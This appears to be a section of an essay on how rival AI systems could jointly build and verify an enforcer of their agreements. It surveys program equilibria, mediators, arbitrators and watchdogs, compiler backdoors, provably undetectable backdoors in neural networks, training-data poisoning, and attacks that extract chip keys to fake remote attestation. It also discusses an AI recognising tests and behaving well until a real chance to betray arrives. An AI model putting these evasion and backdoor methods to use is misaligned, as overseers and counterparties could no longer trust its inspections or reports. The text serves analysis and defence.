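The idea grew out of the problem of verifying another AI's code. If B could read A's code, it might be able to tell whether A would keep a promise. But A can send B any file, and that doesn't prove what A's computer is running. *How could AIs see each other's source code* raises this problem and adds that A would also have to prove what it will run in the future. One reply to it suggests checking what A is running like any other physical fact, for example by attaching a debugger to A's processor and reading its memory. A more thorough method is for A to rebuild itself from scratch while B watches.

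Two AIs that can do this can also build something new:

1. A and B bargain over a decision procedure, a program that determines what the new system will do with everything they own.
2. They build a machine to run it, and each watches the construction to make sure the machine runs the program they agreed on.
3. Each transfers all its resources to the machine.
4. Each shuts down.

In the data-centre example, A and B would each get an expected 40 units a year from fighting now, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40 to fighting. The machine can maintain such a split however fast A would have grown, because A's growing capacity now belongs to the machine. Staged replacement does the same thing in many small steps instead of one transfer.

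The procedure removes the need for a court, but A and B still have to agree on a split. They must also care more about what happens to their goals than about their own survival.

### Reading each other's code instead

If A and B could each prove what code they run, they might not need a third system. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. The simplest such program cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither can defect without changing its code. But one extra comment in B's copy makes both defect, so the method is too fragile for AIs built by different developers.

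A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof about what the other program will do. Critch and colleagues describe a suspicious version, which breaches unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, and a trusting version, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will breach. Each can only consider proofs up to a set length. If the limit is ten characters, the trusting program cooperates even with a program that always breaches, because the proof that the other will breach is longer than that. A limit of a billion characters is enough for it to find the proof and breach.

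If the limit is high enough, two suspicious programs cooperate with each other, while two trusting ones breach. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. A proof that two suspicious programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists and both find it. Two trusting programs instead find a proof that they breach, because such a proof would make them breach.

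Critch and colleagues conclude that even a single game between such programs can be hard to predict. With a jointly built machine, A and B have to analyse only one program, and that program doesn't have to predict what another will do.

A single machine also makes it easier to use chance. Suppose A and B want something they cannot divide and agree to toss a coin for it. If they stay separate, each could choose 0 or 1, with A winning if the sum is even and B winning if it is odd. But if B sees A's number before choosing, B can always win. They could prevent this by publishing hashes of their numbers first, as in the asset swap described earlier. Even then, the side that reveals its number second could refuse once it knows it has lost. A joint machine can toss the coin itself, as long as both sides trust its source of random numbers.

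In theory, the two approaches make the same deals possible. With two parties, either approach can support any outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

### A game with a construction service

A simple game shows why A and B might both go through with joint construction. Suppose a service that both trust can build machines for them. Each party submits a program, and the service builds one machine if the programs are identical and two if they differ. Each party then decides whether to transfer its resources to a machine. If it does, the machine makes that party's moves from then on. Finally, the machines and any party that kept its resources play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the first section.

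Suppose both AIs submit this program: *if both parties have transferred their resources to this machine, keep the deal for both; otherwise, breach.* The table shows the result of each choice, with A's payoff first.

| | B transfers | B acts alone and keeps the deal | B acts alone and breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A transfers** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A acts alone and keeps the deal** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
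| **A acts alone and breaches** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both sides to submit this program and transfer their resources, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose B does this. If A does the same, it gets 3. If A keeps its resources, the machine breaches on B's behalf, so A gets 1 by breaching and 0 by keeping the deal. If A submits a different program and transfers its resources to the second machine, the first machine still breaches, and A gets at most 1. A therefore can't get more than 3, and the same is true for B.

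Mutual breach is also an equilibrium. If B acts alone and breaches, A gets at most 1 whatever it does, so it has no reason to change. But this equilibrium is weak. The table shows that A never does worse by transferring than by acting alone, and it does better if B transfers too. If each side must give up 0.1 to build the machine, A risks losing that amount if it transfers and B stays out. But A gains 2 if B joins, so giving up 0.1 is worthwhile if A thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that B will.

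A harder problem is that A and B may want different programs. A could submit one that gives A an average of 4.2 and B only 1.2, the same division that a first mover could impose with a smart contract. In theory, the machine could enforce any such division up to the point where A gets about 4.33 and B gets 1, which is no more than B would get by refusing.

If A insists on the greedy program and B insists on the even one, the service builds two machines, neither receives both transfers, and each side gets 1. So a trustworthy way to enforce deals doesn't guarantee that A and B will reach a deal. It may make them bargain harder, because they can't renegotiate later.

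### What the game assumes

The game relies on an honest construction service, which two rivals would not have. In the original proposal, the rivals watch each other instead, but that helps only if each side can spot a flaw the other has hidden in the design.

The parties must also be able to transfer everything that matters. Money and chips are easy to hand over, but some of A's power might come from a government licence that it cannot pass on, or from people who trust A and would not trust its replacement. A could also hand over its knowledge and secretly keep a copy, as with model weights in escrow.

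Transfers must also be visible. If B secretly keeps a tenth of its chips, the machine will wrongly conclude that B has transferred everything. This may not matter much if those chips are all B has left, since the machine starts with nearly everything both sides owned. It would matter far more if B had hidden a weapon that could destroy the machine.

The game also assumes that both sides transfer at the same time, but in practice one probably has to go first. If A transfers its resources and shuts down, B may be tempted to delay its own transfer and try to exploit A's absence. A and B can reduce this risk by programming the machine to act exactly as the first side to transfer would have acted until the other side transfers too, so that neither loses anything by going first.

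This solution would reveal A's goals and methods to B, because the machine would need a working model of them and B would see that model when it inspected the design. B might learn how A plans its attacks or how little A would accept in a negotiation. Transferring in small steps limits what A can lose if B stops halfway, but the two would still have to settle who goes first at every step.

### Mediators in game theory

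Game theorists have studied a similar arrangement more thoroughly, without asking how the parties would build it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, analyse mediators, reliable third parties that can make moves for any player who asks them to. Formally, a mediator consists of:

- a set of messages that each player may send it, and
- for every possible group of players who send a message, a rule for choosing that group's moves, possibly at random.

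In the simplest version, the only message players can send is a request for the mediator to play on their behalf. A player who sends it can't then make a different move, but any player may decline and play alone. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which the mediator cooperates for both players if both join, and defects for a player who joins alone. This is the same rule as in the construction game. With Tennenholtz's payoffs, both players get 4 instead of 1.

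An arrangement is a mediated equilibrium if every player prefers to delegate to the mediator as long as the others do. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a central result by Monderer and Tennenholtz. In any symmetric game, where all players have the same options and payoffs, some mediator can achieve the highest possible total payoff in a mediated equilibrium.

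The mediator does this by choosing at random among the best outcomes, so that everyone has the same chance of getting a bad role. *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, gives an example. Suppose ten AIs must each run a job on one of two servers. A job on the first server always has a cost of 1.1. A job on the second has no cost if at most nine jobs run there, but a cost of 1 if all ten do. Each AI is better off on the second server whatever the others do, so without a mediator all ten use it and each has a cost of 1. A mediator can instead send one job, picked at random, to the first server, which lowers each AI's average cost to 0.11. If one AI refuses to join, the mediator sends the other nine jobs to the second server, and the AI that refused has a cost of at least 1.

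### When the parties are unequal

A mediator may fail to reach the best outcome when the parties differ. In another example from Davis and colleagues, A has a job of size 2.41 and B has one of size 1. The delay on the fast server equals the total size of the jobs there, while the delay on the slow server is 3.83 times the total size of its jobs.

| | A's delay | B's delay | Total, weighted by job size |
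|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the fast server | 3.41 | 3.41 | 11.66 |
| B moves to the slow server | 2.41 | 3.83 | 9.66 |

The second arrangement is better overall, but it makes B wait 3.83. B will not agree to that, because it can always use the fast server and wait at most 3.41, whatever the mediator threatens. Randomising does not help, because the only way to compensate B is sometimes to put A's large job on the slow server, which loses as much as it gains. The best mediator therefore does no better than putting both jobs on the fast server, which is 21 percent worse than the best arrangement. Davis and colleagues prove that this is the largest possible shortfall for two jobs with delays of this kind.

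The problem would be easy to solve if A could pay B. B's move would shorten A's delay by 1 and lengthen B's by only 0.41, so A should be willing to pay enough for B to agree. An ordinary mediator controls the players' moves but not their money. When the parties are unequal, a jointly built machine that owned everything would have an advantage over a mediator because it could set aside part of A's assets for B's goals.

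The threat that makes people join is also limited by the resources of those who have joined. Peleg and Procaccia (2020), in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, consider five voters who choose an option by simple plurality. If one voter refuses to join, the mediator can punish that voter by casting the other four votes for the option that voter likes least. But if three voters leave together and agree on an option, the mediator has only two votes and can't change the result.

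A machine that held only B's resources would have the same problem if A were much stronger. In the data-centre example, from next year A will refuse to join unless the machine gives it at least the 64 units it could get by fighting. A and B therefore have to build the machine before A pulls ahead, and if that takes longer than a year, B may attack before they finish.

A mediator's ability to enforce a deal also depends on what it can observe. Peleg and Procaccia distinguish mediators that observe only which players stayed out from those that also observe what those players did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first kind is enough, because breaching is the best response to either move by the player who stayed out. But A could keep its forces and put them at either of two sites when the machine could strike only one. If the machine could not detect which site A had chosen, it would miss half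 the time.

### More than two parties

Joint construction becomes less stable with more parties. Suppose three AIs share an output of 90, and any two of them could take all of it by force. An even division gives each AI 30, but A and B could build their own machine without C and get 45 each. C could then offer A 50 to switch sides. No division is stable, because some pair always gets 60 or less in total and could take all 90. *Freaky unfairness* makes a similar objection to a plan in which all players run the same fair program. The plan can survive one player leaving and still fail when several leave together.

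Monderer and Tennenholtz call an arrangement a strong mediated equilibrium if no group can leave together in a way that benefits all its members. According to Tennenholtz, a symmetric game always has such an equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff if the game is "balanced", meaning that the gains can be divided so that no group could do better by itself. The game with three AIs is not balanced.

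If the number of players *n* in a symmetric game is divisible by *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*), some mediator can achieve the highest total payoff without any group of up to *k* players gaining by leaving. This guarantee covers pairs when the number of players is even, groups of up to three when it is a multiple of six, and groups of up to five when it is a multiple of 120. Two equal AIs therefore always meet the condition for pairs. For numbers of players that don't meet the condition, a suitable mediator may or may not exist.

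### Mediators that learn

These results assume someone already knows the best rule for the mediator to follow. Ivanov and colleagues tested whether a mediator could learn such a rule. They trained simple agents and a mediator together in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of a game in which players contribute to a common pot. The agents tried to maximise their own rewards and could refuse to use the mediator.

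When the mediator tried only to maximise the total reward, agents sometimes refused to join, either because it neglected their interests or because they did better by exploiting those who had joined. Ivanov and colleagues fixed this by adding constraints to the mediator's training that made joining worthwhile for each agent. The mediator also had more power when agents had to join for several steps at a time instead of being free to leave after each one. Joint construction is the extreme case, because A and B cannot leave after shutting down.

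The agents were far simpler than the AIs in this proposal, and the researchers' software guaranteed that the mediator would do what it had offered. But the results suggest that a machine designed only to do the most good overall may not attract the parties it needs, even if nobody doubts that it will do what it offers.

### An arbitrator that only judges sincerity

If A and B are unwilling to shut down or to build anything strong enough to punish them, they could build an arbitrator that examines both and reports whether their promises are sincere. This could help if each AI would keep its word even at a loss but is too complicated for the other to understand.

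The arbitrator would need to be much more capable than the systems it examined, and nobody knows how much more. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and the roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302, yet biologists who have mapped all of the worm's neurons still struggle to predict what it will do. The arbitrator's task might be somewhat easier, because A could give it every number in A's network, whereas the worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they influence one another. Finding a hidden intention in a network might also be easier than hiding one there.

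The arbitrator could also run copies of A in invented situations, including some in which A had a chance to betray B. It could learn something from the copies' behaviour even if it did not understand how A worked. But a capable A might recognise the test and behave well until it faced a real opportunity. The arbitrator would probably have to combine such tests with evidence about A's training, its past behaviour and any small inconsistencies in how it acted.

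All this could take a lot of computing power. Suppose the arbitrator needs ten times as much as either party has. A and B together have only twice as much as either one, so they could not build it even if they contributed everything they had. An arbitrator that works slowly needs less computing power at any one time, but its answer comes later. If examining A takes as much computation as A performs in a year, and each side contributes 10 percent of its computing power, the examination takes five years. By then, A may have changed so much that the result is useless.

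A and B should also spend no more on the arbitrator than peace saves them, which is 20 units a year in the data-centre example. As they become more capable, the arbitrator must too, and its costs may rise faster than the value of the promises it checks. But they might need it only for a short period if a few early agreements settled most of what they could fight over.

To guard against later changes to A, the arbitrator could instead examine a smaller network that A would use only for decisions covered by the deal. A smart contract could then accept those decisions only if A proved that the network had produced them. This would let A improve the rest of itself, but it would not stop A from acting outside the contract.

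A network of existing AIs might sometimes do the arbitrator's job with less effort. If C shares much of A's design and has a long history with B, C might understand A well enough to vouch for it, and B might believe C. But trust weakens along a chain. If each judgment in a chain of three is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 percent of the time. C could also favour A because their designs are similar.

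### A watchdog that reads both parties' code

A less ambitious option is a watchdog that looks for specific signs of cheating and does not try to understand A and B completely. It would work as follows:

1. A and B agree on the watchdog's code, including a list of forbidden patterns, and both can read that code at any time.
2. Each gives the watchdog permission to read its own code and goals as they change.
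3. The watchdog compares what it reads with the list and publishes a verdict on each party.
4. If it lacks the computing power to read everything in a given month, it publishes that fact instead.

A and B cannot see the watchdog's working memory, because each could use it to read the other's secrets. The fourth step prevents A from hiding a violation by filling its code with millions of useless lines. If A does this, the watchdog reports that it could not finish. A and B can then agree to give the watchdog more computing power, or A can shorten its code. If A does neither, B has reason to stop trusting A.

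Even a published verdict could leak A's secrets if B could add patterns to the list without A's consent. B could add a pattern that matched only one version of A's plans and see whether the watchdog gave a warning. Each verdict gives B one yes-or-no answer, and twenty such answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. Both sides should therefore have to approve every change to the list.

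The watchdog is easier to fool than an arbitrator because A knows exactly what the watchdog checks for. A could run a private copy of it on every planned change to its own code and install only the changes that passed. A watchdog also works better on ordinary programs than on neural networks. A programmer can search a program for an instruction that sends data to a forbidden address, but nobody knows how to reliably list the patterns in a network's weights that would mean it was planning an attack.

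Like the arbitrator, the watchdog cannot punish anyone. A warning helps B only if B still has time to defend itself or if the verdict triggers something else, such as the loss of a deposit. In the second case, the watchdog acts as an oracle, and the deposit has to allow for its mistakes. A and B would also have to confirm that the computer publishing the verdicts was running the watchdog's code, which is the same problem that led to the idea of joint construction.

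## Who verifies the enforcer?

A and B each have to verify the enforcer, because each would lose if it secretly favoured the other. Both need to check that the design matches the deal, that the builders followed the design, that the machine in charge is running the finished system, and that no later update will undo any of this.

| What B checks | How | What can defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| The design matches the deal | Read the rules and look for outcomes that satisfy them but betray the deal | Gaps in the rules, or harmful code that looks like an honest mistake |
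| The builders followed the design | Rebuild the system with separate tools, or repeat its training | Corrupted tools, or rigged random numbers |
| The machine is running that system | Ask its chip for a signed report | A dishonest chip maker, or an owner who extracts the chip's key |
| Updates keep it that way | Require both signatures for every change | A party that blocks repairs, or a flaw that survives the update |

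If each check were 95 percent reliable and failed independently of the others, there would still be a 19 percent chance that at least one had missed something.

The main argument for joint construction is that neither side can secretly bias a system that the other helps to build, at least if the two are about equally capable. The argument seems right for ordinary software but is less convincing for trained neural networks and chips. It fails when one side is much better at hiding flaws than the other is at finding them.

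### Reading the design

B can read every line of an ordinary program but may still miss a flaw planted in it. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write innocent-looking code that did something harmful, ideally in a way that could pass for a mistake. If B can't tell a planted flaw from a mistake, it has to rule out both.

Strict coding rules make an enforcer easier to verify. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which writes software for spacecraft, requires every loop to have a limit on its repetitions that a checking tool can confirm. It also bans functions that call themselves and programs that claim new memory after starting up. A and B could adopt similar rules, which would leave fewer places to hide a flaw.

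A neural network's design consists of its structure, training data and training procedure. B cannot tell from reading these what the trained network will do, so B can only finish checking the design after training, mostly by testing. A and B could avoid this problem by writing the enforcer entirely in ordinary code. Ordinary code can outperform any human at some tasks, as the chess program Stockfish did for years before it adopted a neural network in 2020. But nobody has written a program by hand that interprets vague terms as well as a language model does.

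Ciliberto and colleagues suggest keeping a list of every assumption a contract's guarantees depend on. The parties would mark each one as proved, the responsibility of a named party, a risk reduced by testing or monitoring, or an accepted risk. B could at least use the list to see how much of the enforcer it was taking on trust.

### Thompson's compiler

Even if the design is perfect, the tools that turn it into a working system may be corrupt. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how he had hidden a backdoor in a compiler for the Unix operating system:

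1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a secret password that only he knew.
2. He made a second change, so that whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it added both changes to the new compiler.
3. He translated this altered source code once and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He removed both changes from the source code.

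From then on, anyone who read the source code of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong, but the corrupt compiler would put the backdoor back every time someone used it. Thompson warned that the same trick works with any program that handles other programs, and that it is harder to detect the closer the program is to the hardware.

If A supplied the compiler for the enforcer, B could read every line of source code, watch the whole construction and still end up with an enforcer that A could control with a secret password.

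### Rebuilding with separate tools

Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, presents a test for this attack, which he developed in a 2009 dissertation. For a compiler that normally translates its own source code, it works as follows:

1. B translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies, although its machine instructions will differ from the suspect's.
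2. B uses the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. B compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If A has hidden nothing in the suspect, the two files are identical, because both came from compilers that follow the same source code. Otherwise, the files differ. The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, which most compilers do or can be made to do.

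Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted.

The second compiler only needs to be free of hidden behaviour that would affect this test. B can choose it after A has finished its work, or write one itself. Suppose there are ten suitable compilers and A has secretly corrupted three of them to protect its backdoor. If B picks one at random, A has a 30 percent chance of escaping detection. If B runs the test with three different compilers picked at random, A escapes only if all three are corrupt, which has a probability of 1 in 120.

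Wheeler stresses that the test only confirms that the compiler matches its source code. The source code may still do something B doesn't want. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding code to their programs to collect usage data. A test of this kind would not normally reveal such behavior.

Chips are harder to check than software because engineers have no simple way to compare two chips bit by bit. Wheeler cites a 2016 University of Michigan demonstration of a sabotaged processor that a single factory employee could have produced. He also mentions an X-ray technique that might eventually let engineers compare a finished chip with its design without damaging the chip. There is often a legal obstacle too, because companies that license out parts of a chip's design may forbid others from examining them.

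For ordinary software, joint construction works as its supporters hope, as long as B can rebuild everything with tools A did not choose.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A neural network has no readable source code that B can compare it with. If B trains a second network on different equipment or with different random numbers, the weights will differ even if everyone is honest. So B might try to inspect the finished network instead.

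Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspecting a model can fail to reveal a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company can plant a backdoor that lets it get any loan approved by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

One backdoor works for any model and relies on digital signatures. The altered model checks whether each input contains a hidden signature that only the company can produce. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but without the company's secret key it has no practical way to find one that the altered model treats differently from the original. Someone who can read the model's weights might still detect the backdoor.

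The other kind stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for simple networks with one hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. Even if it later reveals those numbers, no efficient test can distinguish them from honest ones. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

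Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks with many layers. In their construction, the first layer compresses an input of *n* numbers into *m* numbers using a fixed table of random values. The trainer chooses the table so that it knows a secret pattern *z* that the network barely notices:

M(*x* + *z*) ≈ M(*x*),

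where M(*x*) is the network's output for the input *x*. If a network like this watched sensors for signs of a breach, A could alter the readings by *z* and the network would respond almost as if nothing had changed. Without the secret, finding any such pair of inputs would take an impractical amount of computing.

This backdoor is almost undetectable, even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs that they barely distinguish, so finding such a pair does not prove that anyone planted it. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the difference between honest and altered networks is at most about √(*m*/*n*). If the first layer compressed its input by a factor of 100, this bound would be 0.1, and the best possible inspector would identify the altered network at most about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

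The proof covers only networks that have a random first layer and whose remaining layers never shrink or stretch differences between inputs too much. Most large models don't meet these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions that would let someone without the secret key produce misleading inputs at least as powerful as those from the backdoor.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, applied the idea to standard image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a common set of test images, their backdoor worked more than 93 percent of the time and lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three established detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. However, their proof of undetectability compares the altered model with an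 honest one with random noise added. If B had a record of the original training, it could notice that the weights no longer matched and reject the model.

Nobody has planted a provably undetectable backdoor in a large language model by a practical method. A theoretical construction covers language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use.

### Backdoors that B could find

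Detection works much better when A can influence the enforcer only through its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who adds training examples that teach the model a secret rule, such as "misbehave whenever the input has this property". Because the model has to learn the rule from those examples, B could learn it too by training its own model on equally many examples. A rule too hard for B to learn this way would also be too hard for A to install.

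Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, both the attack and the reconstruction failed.

But B needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and the model's weights don't provide them. If A plans to use the backdoor only once, B may not see an example until it's too late. Joint construction could help, because a complete record of the training data would contain A's examples, though B would still have to work out which they were.

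Detection can work well when the attack is of a familiar kind. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that write by filling in hidden words instead of adding one word after another. Across 40 combinations of models and poisoned training data, its method had an average detection rate of 99.3 percent, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The best of the older methods averaged 54.8 percent. Retraining the models with the triggers the method had identified cut the attacks' success rate from 95 to 1 percent. But the tests covered only two types of attack, and A would presumably design its backdoor to avoid every detector B was known to have.

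B could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input, which can mask a small secret change. B has to know roughly how large A's changes could be, because otherwise A could prepare a backdoor that survives the noise. They also show that the signature backdoor can survive more training on clean data, so that method isn't reliable either.

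### Recording and repeating the training

The bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example receives a finished model, but A and B can watch theirs being trained. This difference matters because the hardest backdoors to detect depend on control of the random numbers used in training.

A and B can generate the random numbers for the training together, using the same method as the coin toss described earlier. Each picks a number and publishes a hash of it before either reveals its number. They then combine the two numbers into a single starting value, from which a standard program generates all the random numbers. As long as one of them chose at random, the other could not have steered the result. Either could still force a restart by refusing to reveal its number, but a few restarts would give it almost no chance of getting random numbers that happened to contain a backdoor it knew about.

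Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor requires A to choose the values in the first layer, which don't change during training. To defeat it, B could generate the layer from the agreed starting value and compare it with the one in the finished network. This would take little computation because B wouldn't have to repeat any of the training.

Other forms of cheating might happen later in training, so B also needs a record of the training run. The trainer saves a copy of the network at regular intervals, publishes the hash of each copy, and keeps the data and code it used. B then picks some intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each one, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy.

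Suppose the training is divided into 1,000 intervals and B repeats 100 of them, chosen at random. If A tampered with 50 intervals, B has a better than 99 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. If A tampered with only one, the chance is 10 percent. For a system that controls everything A and B own, it may be worth having both sides run the whole training and compare results after every interval.

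Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so two runs may not match exactly even if neither side cheats. If B accepts small differences, A may be able to hide something in them. The two sides can reduce this risk by using identical chips and fixing the order of the calculations, but then both depend on the same hardware.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verifying the training works only when everyone has agreed on the procedure. If A also contributes the expertise, B can confirm that A followed the procedure but may not understand what it produces. A could then bias the enforcer openly, by choosing data or a training method that B has no reason to question.

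### How remote attestation works

After A and B have built a system they trust, B still needs to know that the machine making decisions is running it. If B can't be there in person, it can use remote attestation:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It signs with a root key, which it keeps.
2. When the enforcer starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded into a protected area of memory.
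3. B sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hash, B's number and a public key belonging to the running software.
5. B checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that its number is in the report, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
6. B compares the hash with the hash of the system it helped to build. If they match, it uses the public key to communicate with that software and no other.

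B needs its own copy of the system for the last step. If A supplied the expected hash, B would learn only that the machine was running whatever A had chosen.

Trusting the report also means trusting whoever controls the root key. The manufacturer could certify a fake chip that would sign any report it was given. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make most of the chips used for this purpose in data centres, are all American. If A belonged to the United States and B to China, B would have to trust that the American government could not force one of these companies to help A. A and B could instead run the enforcer on two machines with chips from rival countries, and carry out a decision only if both machines produced it. An attacker would then have to compromise both chips to bias a decision, but could still block a decision by compromising either chip.

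### When a party owns the machine

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on this kind of hardware, all of which required physical access to a machine. Battering RAM defeated protections on Intel and AMD server chips with equipment that cost about $50. WireTap extracted the key that an Intel chip uses to sign its reports. TEE.fail used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract such keys from newer Intel machines with up-to-date software, and it could also undermine the protections on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD responded that their protections were not designed to withstand such physical attacks.

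If A owns the machine that runs the enforcer and extracts the chip's key, it can replace the enforcer with a different program and sign a report that the original is still running. B's check would still succeed. The equipment needed to extract the key would cost A almost nothing compared with the data centres at stake.

Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check what it runs. But the physical attacks suggest that the host matters a great deal when it is also a party to the contract. A travel agency would probably not break into a chip for a 300-euro fee, but a rival AI might do so to gain control of an economy.

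A and B should therefore keep the machine somewhere that neither can reach alone. They could guard the building together, seal the machine and monitor it with cameras from both sides. B should record which chip is inside and accept reports only from that chip. Otherwise, A could extract a key from a similar chip elsewhere and use it to impersonate the enforcer. Remote attestation would then protect against attempts to change the software from outside, while the guards would protect the chip.

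None of this gives B any information about machines it doesn't know exist, such as those in a hidden data centre.

### Who controls the updates

An enforcer that nobody can update will keep its flaws, and it may become obsolete as A and B grow more capable. But an update can leave A and B with a system that neither has checked.

A and B should both have to sign every update. Before signing, each should rebuild the new version from its source code. They shouldn't let the old enforcer build or approve its own replacement, because a backdoor could then pass from one version to the next, as it did in Thompson's compiler. The machine must also refuse to install older versions. Otherwise A could reinstall one with a flaw it knows how to exploit, because B's signature on that version would still be valid.

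Each update is another chance for B to miss a harmful flaw. If each update has a 1 percent chance of containing one that B misses, the chance that at least one gets through in five years of monthly updates is 45 percent. Quarterly updates would lower that to 18 percent, but would leave existing flaws unrepaired for longer. The list of assumptions that Ciliberto and colleagues propose could reduce the work of checking updates. If a payment company changed its access rules, the parties could see which parts of the argument relied on the old rules and recheck only those.

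If an enforcer keeps learning, its weights keep changing, and nobody could check every change. A and B could freeze the weights and allow further training only at agreed times, with a full record. But the enforcer would then fall behind between updates if A kept improving.

As with a smart contract, A could refuse to sign the repair of a flaw that benefits it. To prevent this, the parties could agree in advance that if either side finds an input on which the enforcer breaks its own written rules, the enforcer immediately stops using the affected part. They could confirm the flaw by running the enforcer on that input. Both would still have to sign the repair, but A couldn't keep benefiting from the flaw in the meantime. This helps only if B can find the flaw and the rule it breaks is precise enough to test.

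### Who guards the guardians?

Every check in this section depends on something else that might need checking. B uses a second compiler to test the first, but the second runs on an operating system, which runs on a chip, which came from a factory. In a mailing-list reply to Wheeler, Evron noted that this chain could go on forever unless people take something on faith at some point (*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, 2009).

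The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed the same problem for human institutions in his 2007 Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?" The question comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the men he hired to watch his wife. If each guardian obeys the rules only because another would punish violations, someone has to guard the last one. Hurwicz considered whether the chain could end with a guardian who prefers to apply the rules even when nobody is watching.

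An enforcer with nothing to gain from cheating would end the chain in a similar way. A time lock has nothing to gain because it has no goals. A and B would have to confirm that training had not given an intelligent enforcer unintended goals, which is as hard as confirming that A itself is sincere. If the enforcer wanted anything, A could bribe it. An enforcer that controlled all 100 units a year from the data centres could keep them all even if nobody bribed it.

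Another way to end the chain is to make its last part small enough for both sides to check completely. An intelligent enforcer could propose decisions, while a short program that both sides had verified would stop it from ever transferring more than an agreed amount. B would then know the most it could lose without having to understand how the enforcer thinks. But the program would have to run on a chip simple enough to inspect, and it could not check whether a decision within the limit was fair.

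A and B could also guard the enforcer themselves by keeping the power to switch it off. It then matters a lot whether one of them can switch it off alone.

| Who can switch it off | If the enforcer is honest | If it secretly favours A |
|---|---|---|
| Either side alone | A can switch it off and break the deal | B can escape |
| Only both together | Neither can escape the deal | A refuses, and B is trapped |

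A penalty for switching off the enforcer can combine the advantages of both rules. In the data-centre example, A would gain 14 units a year by dropping the even split once it was stronger. Either side could therefore have the right to switch off the enforcer, as long as A lost at least 14 units a year by doing so. If B faced the same penalty, its right would be nearly useless. By then B could expect only 16 units a year from a fight, or 2 after the penalty, so a biased enforcer could cut B's share from 50 to just above 2 before B would gain by switching it off.

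It would be better if only A had to pay a penalty for stopping the enforcer. B has no reason to stop an honest enforcer that gives it 50, and without a penalty it could stop a biased one as soon as its share fell below 16. A's penalty would have to be held in a separate escrow, because an enforcer that has been stopped can't collect it.

### When the weaker side should refuse

Suppose A is much better than B at building AI systems and does most of the work on the enforcer. B inspects it before signing, and so far has been able to find at least some of A's flaws. If the enforcer is honest, each gets 50 units a year. If A plants a flaw that B misses, A eventually gets all 100 and B gets nothing. If B finds the flaw, the deal collapses and they fight immediately, which gives each an expected 40.

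Let *d* be the chance that B finds a planted flaw. Planting one gives A an average of 100(1 − *d*) + 40*d*, while honesty gives it 50. An A that cares only about its own share will therefore plant a flaw whenever

100 − 60*d* > 50, or *d* < 5/6.

If B's inspections catch fewer than five in six flaws, B should refuse the deal even when an inspection finds nothing. At that detection rate, A would always plant a flaw, so finding nothing would only mean that B had missed it.

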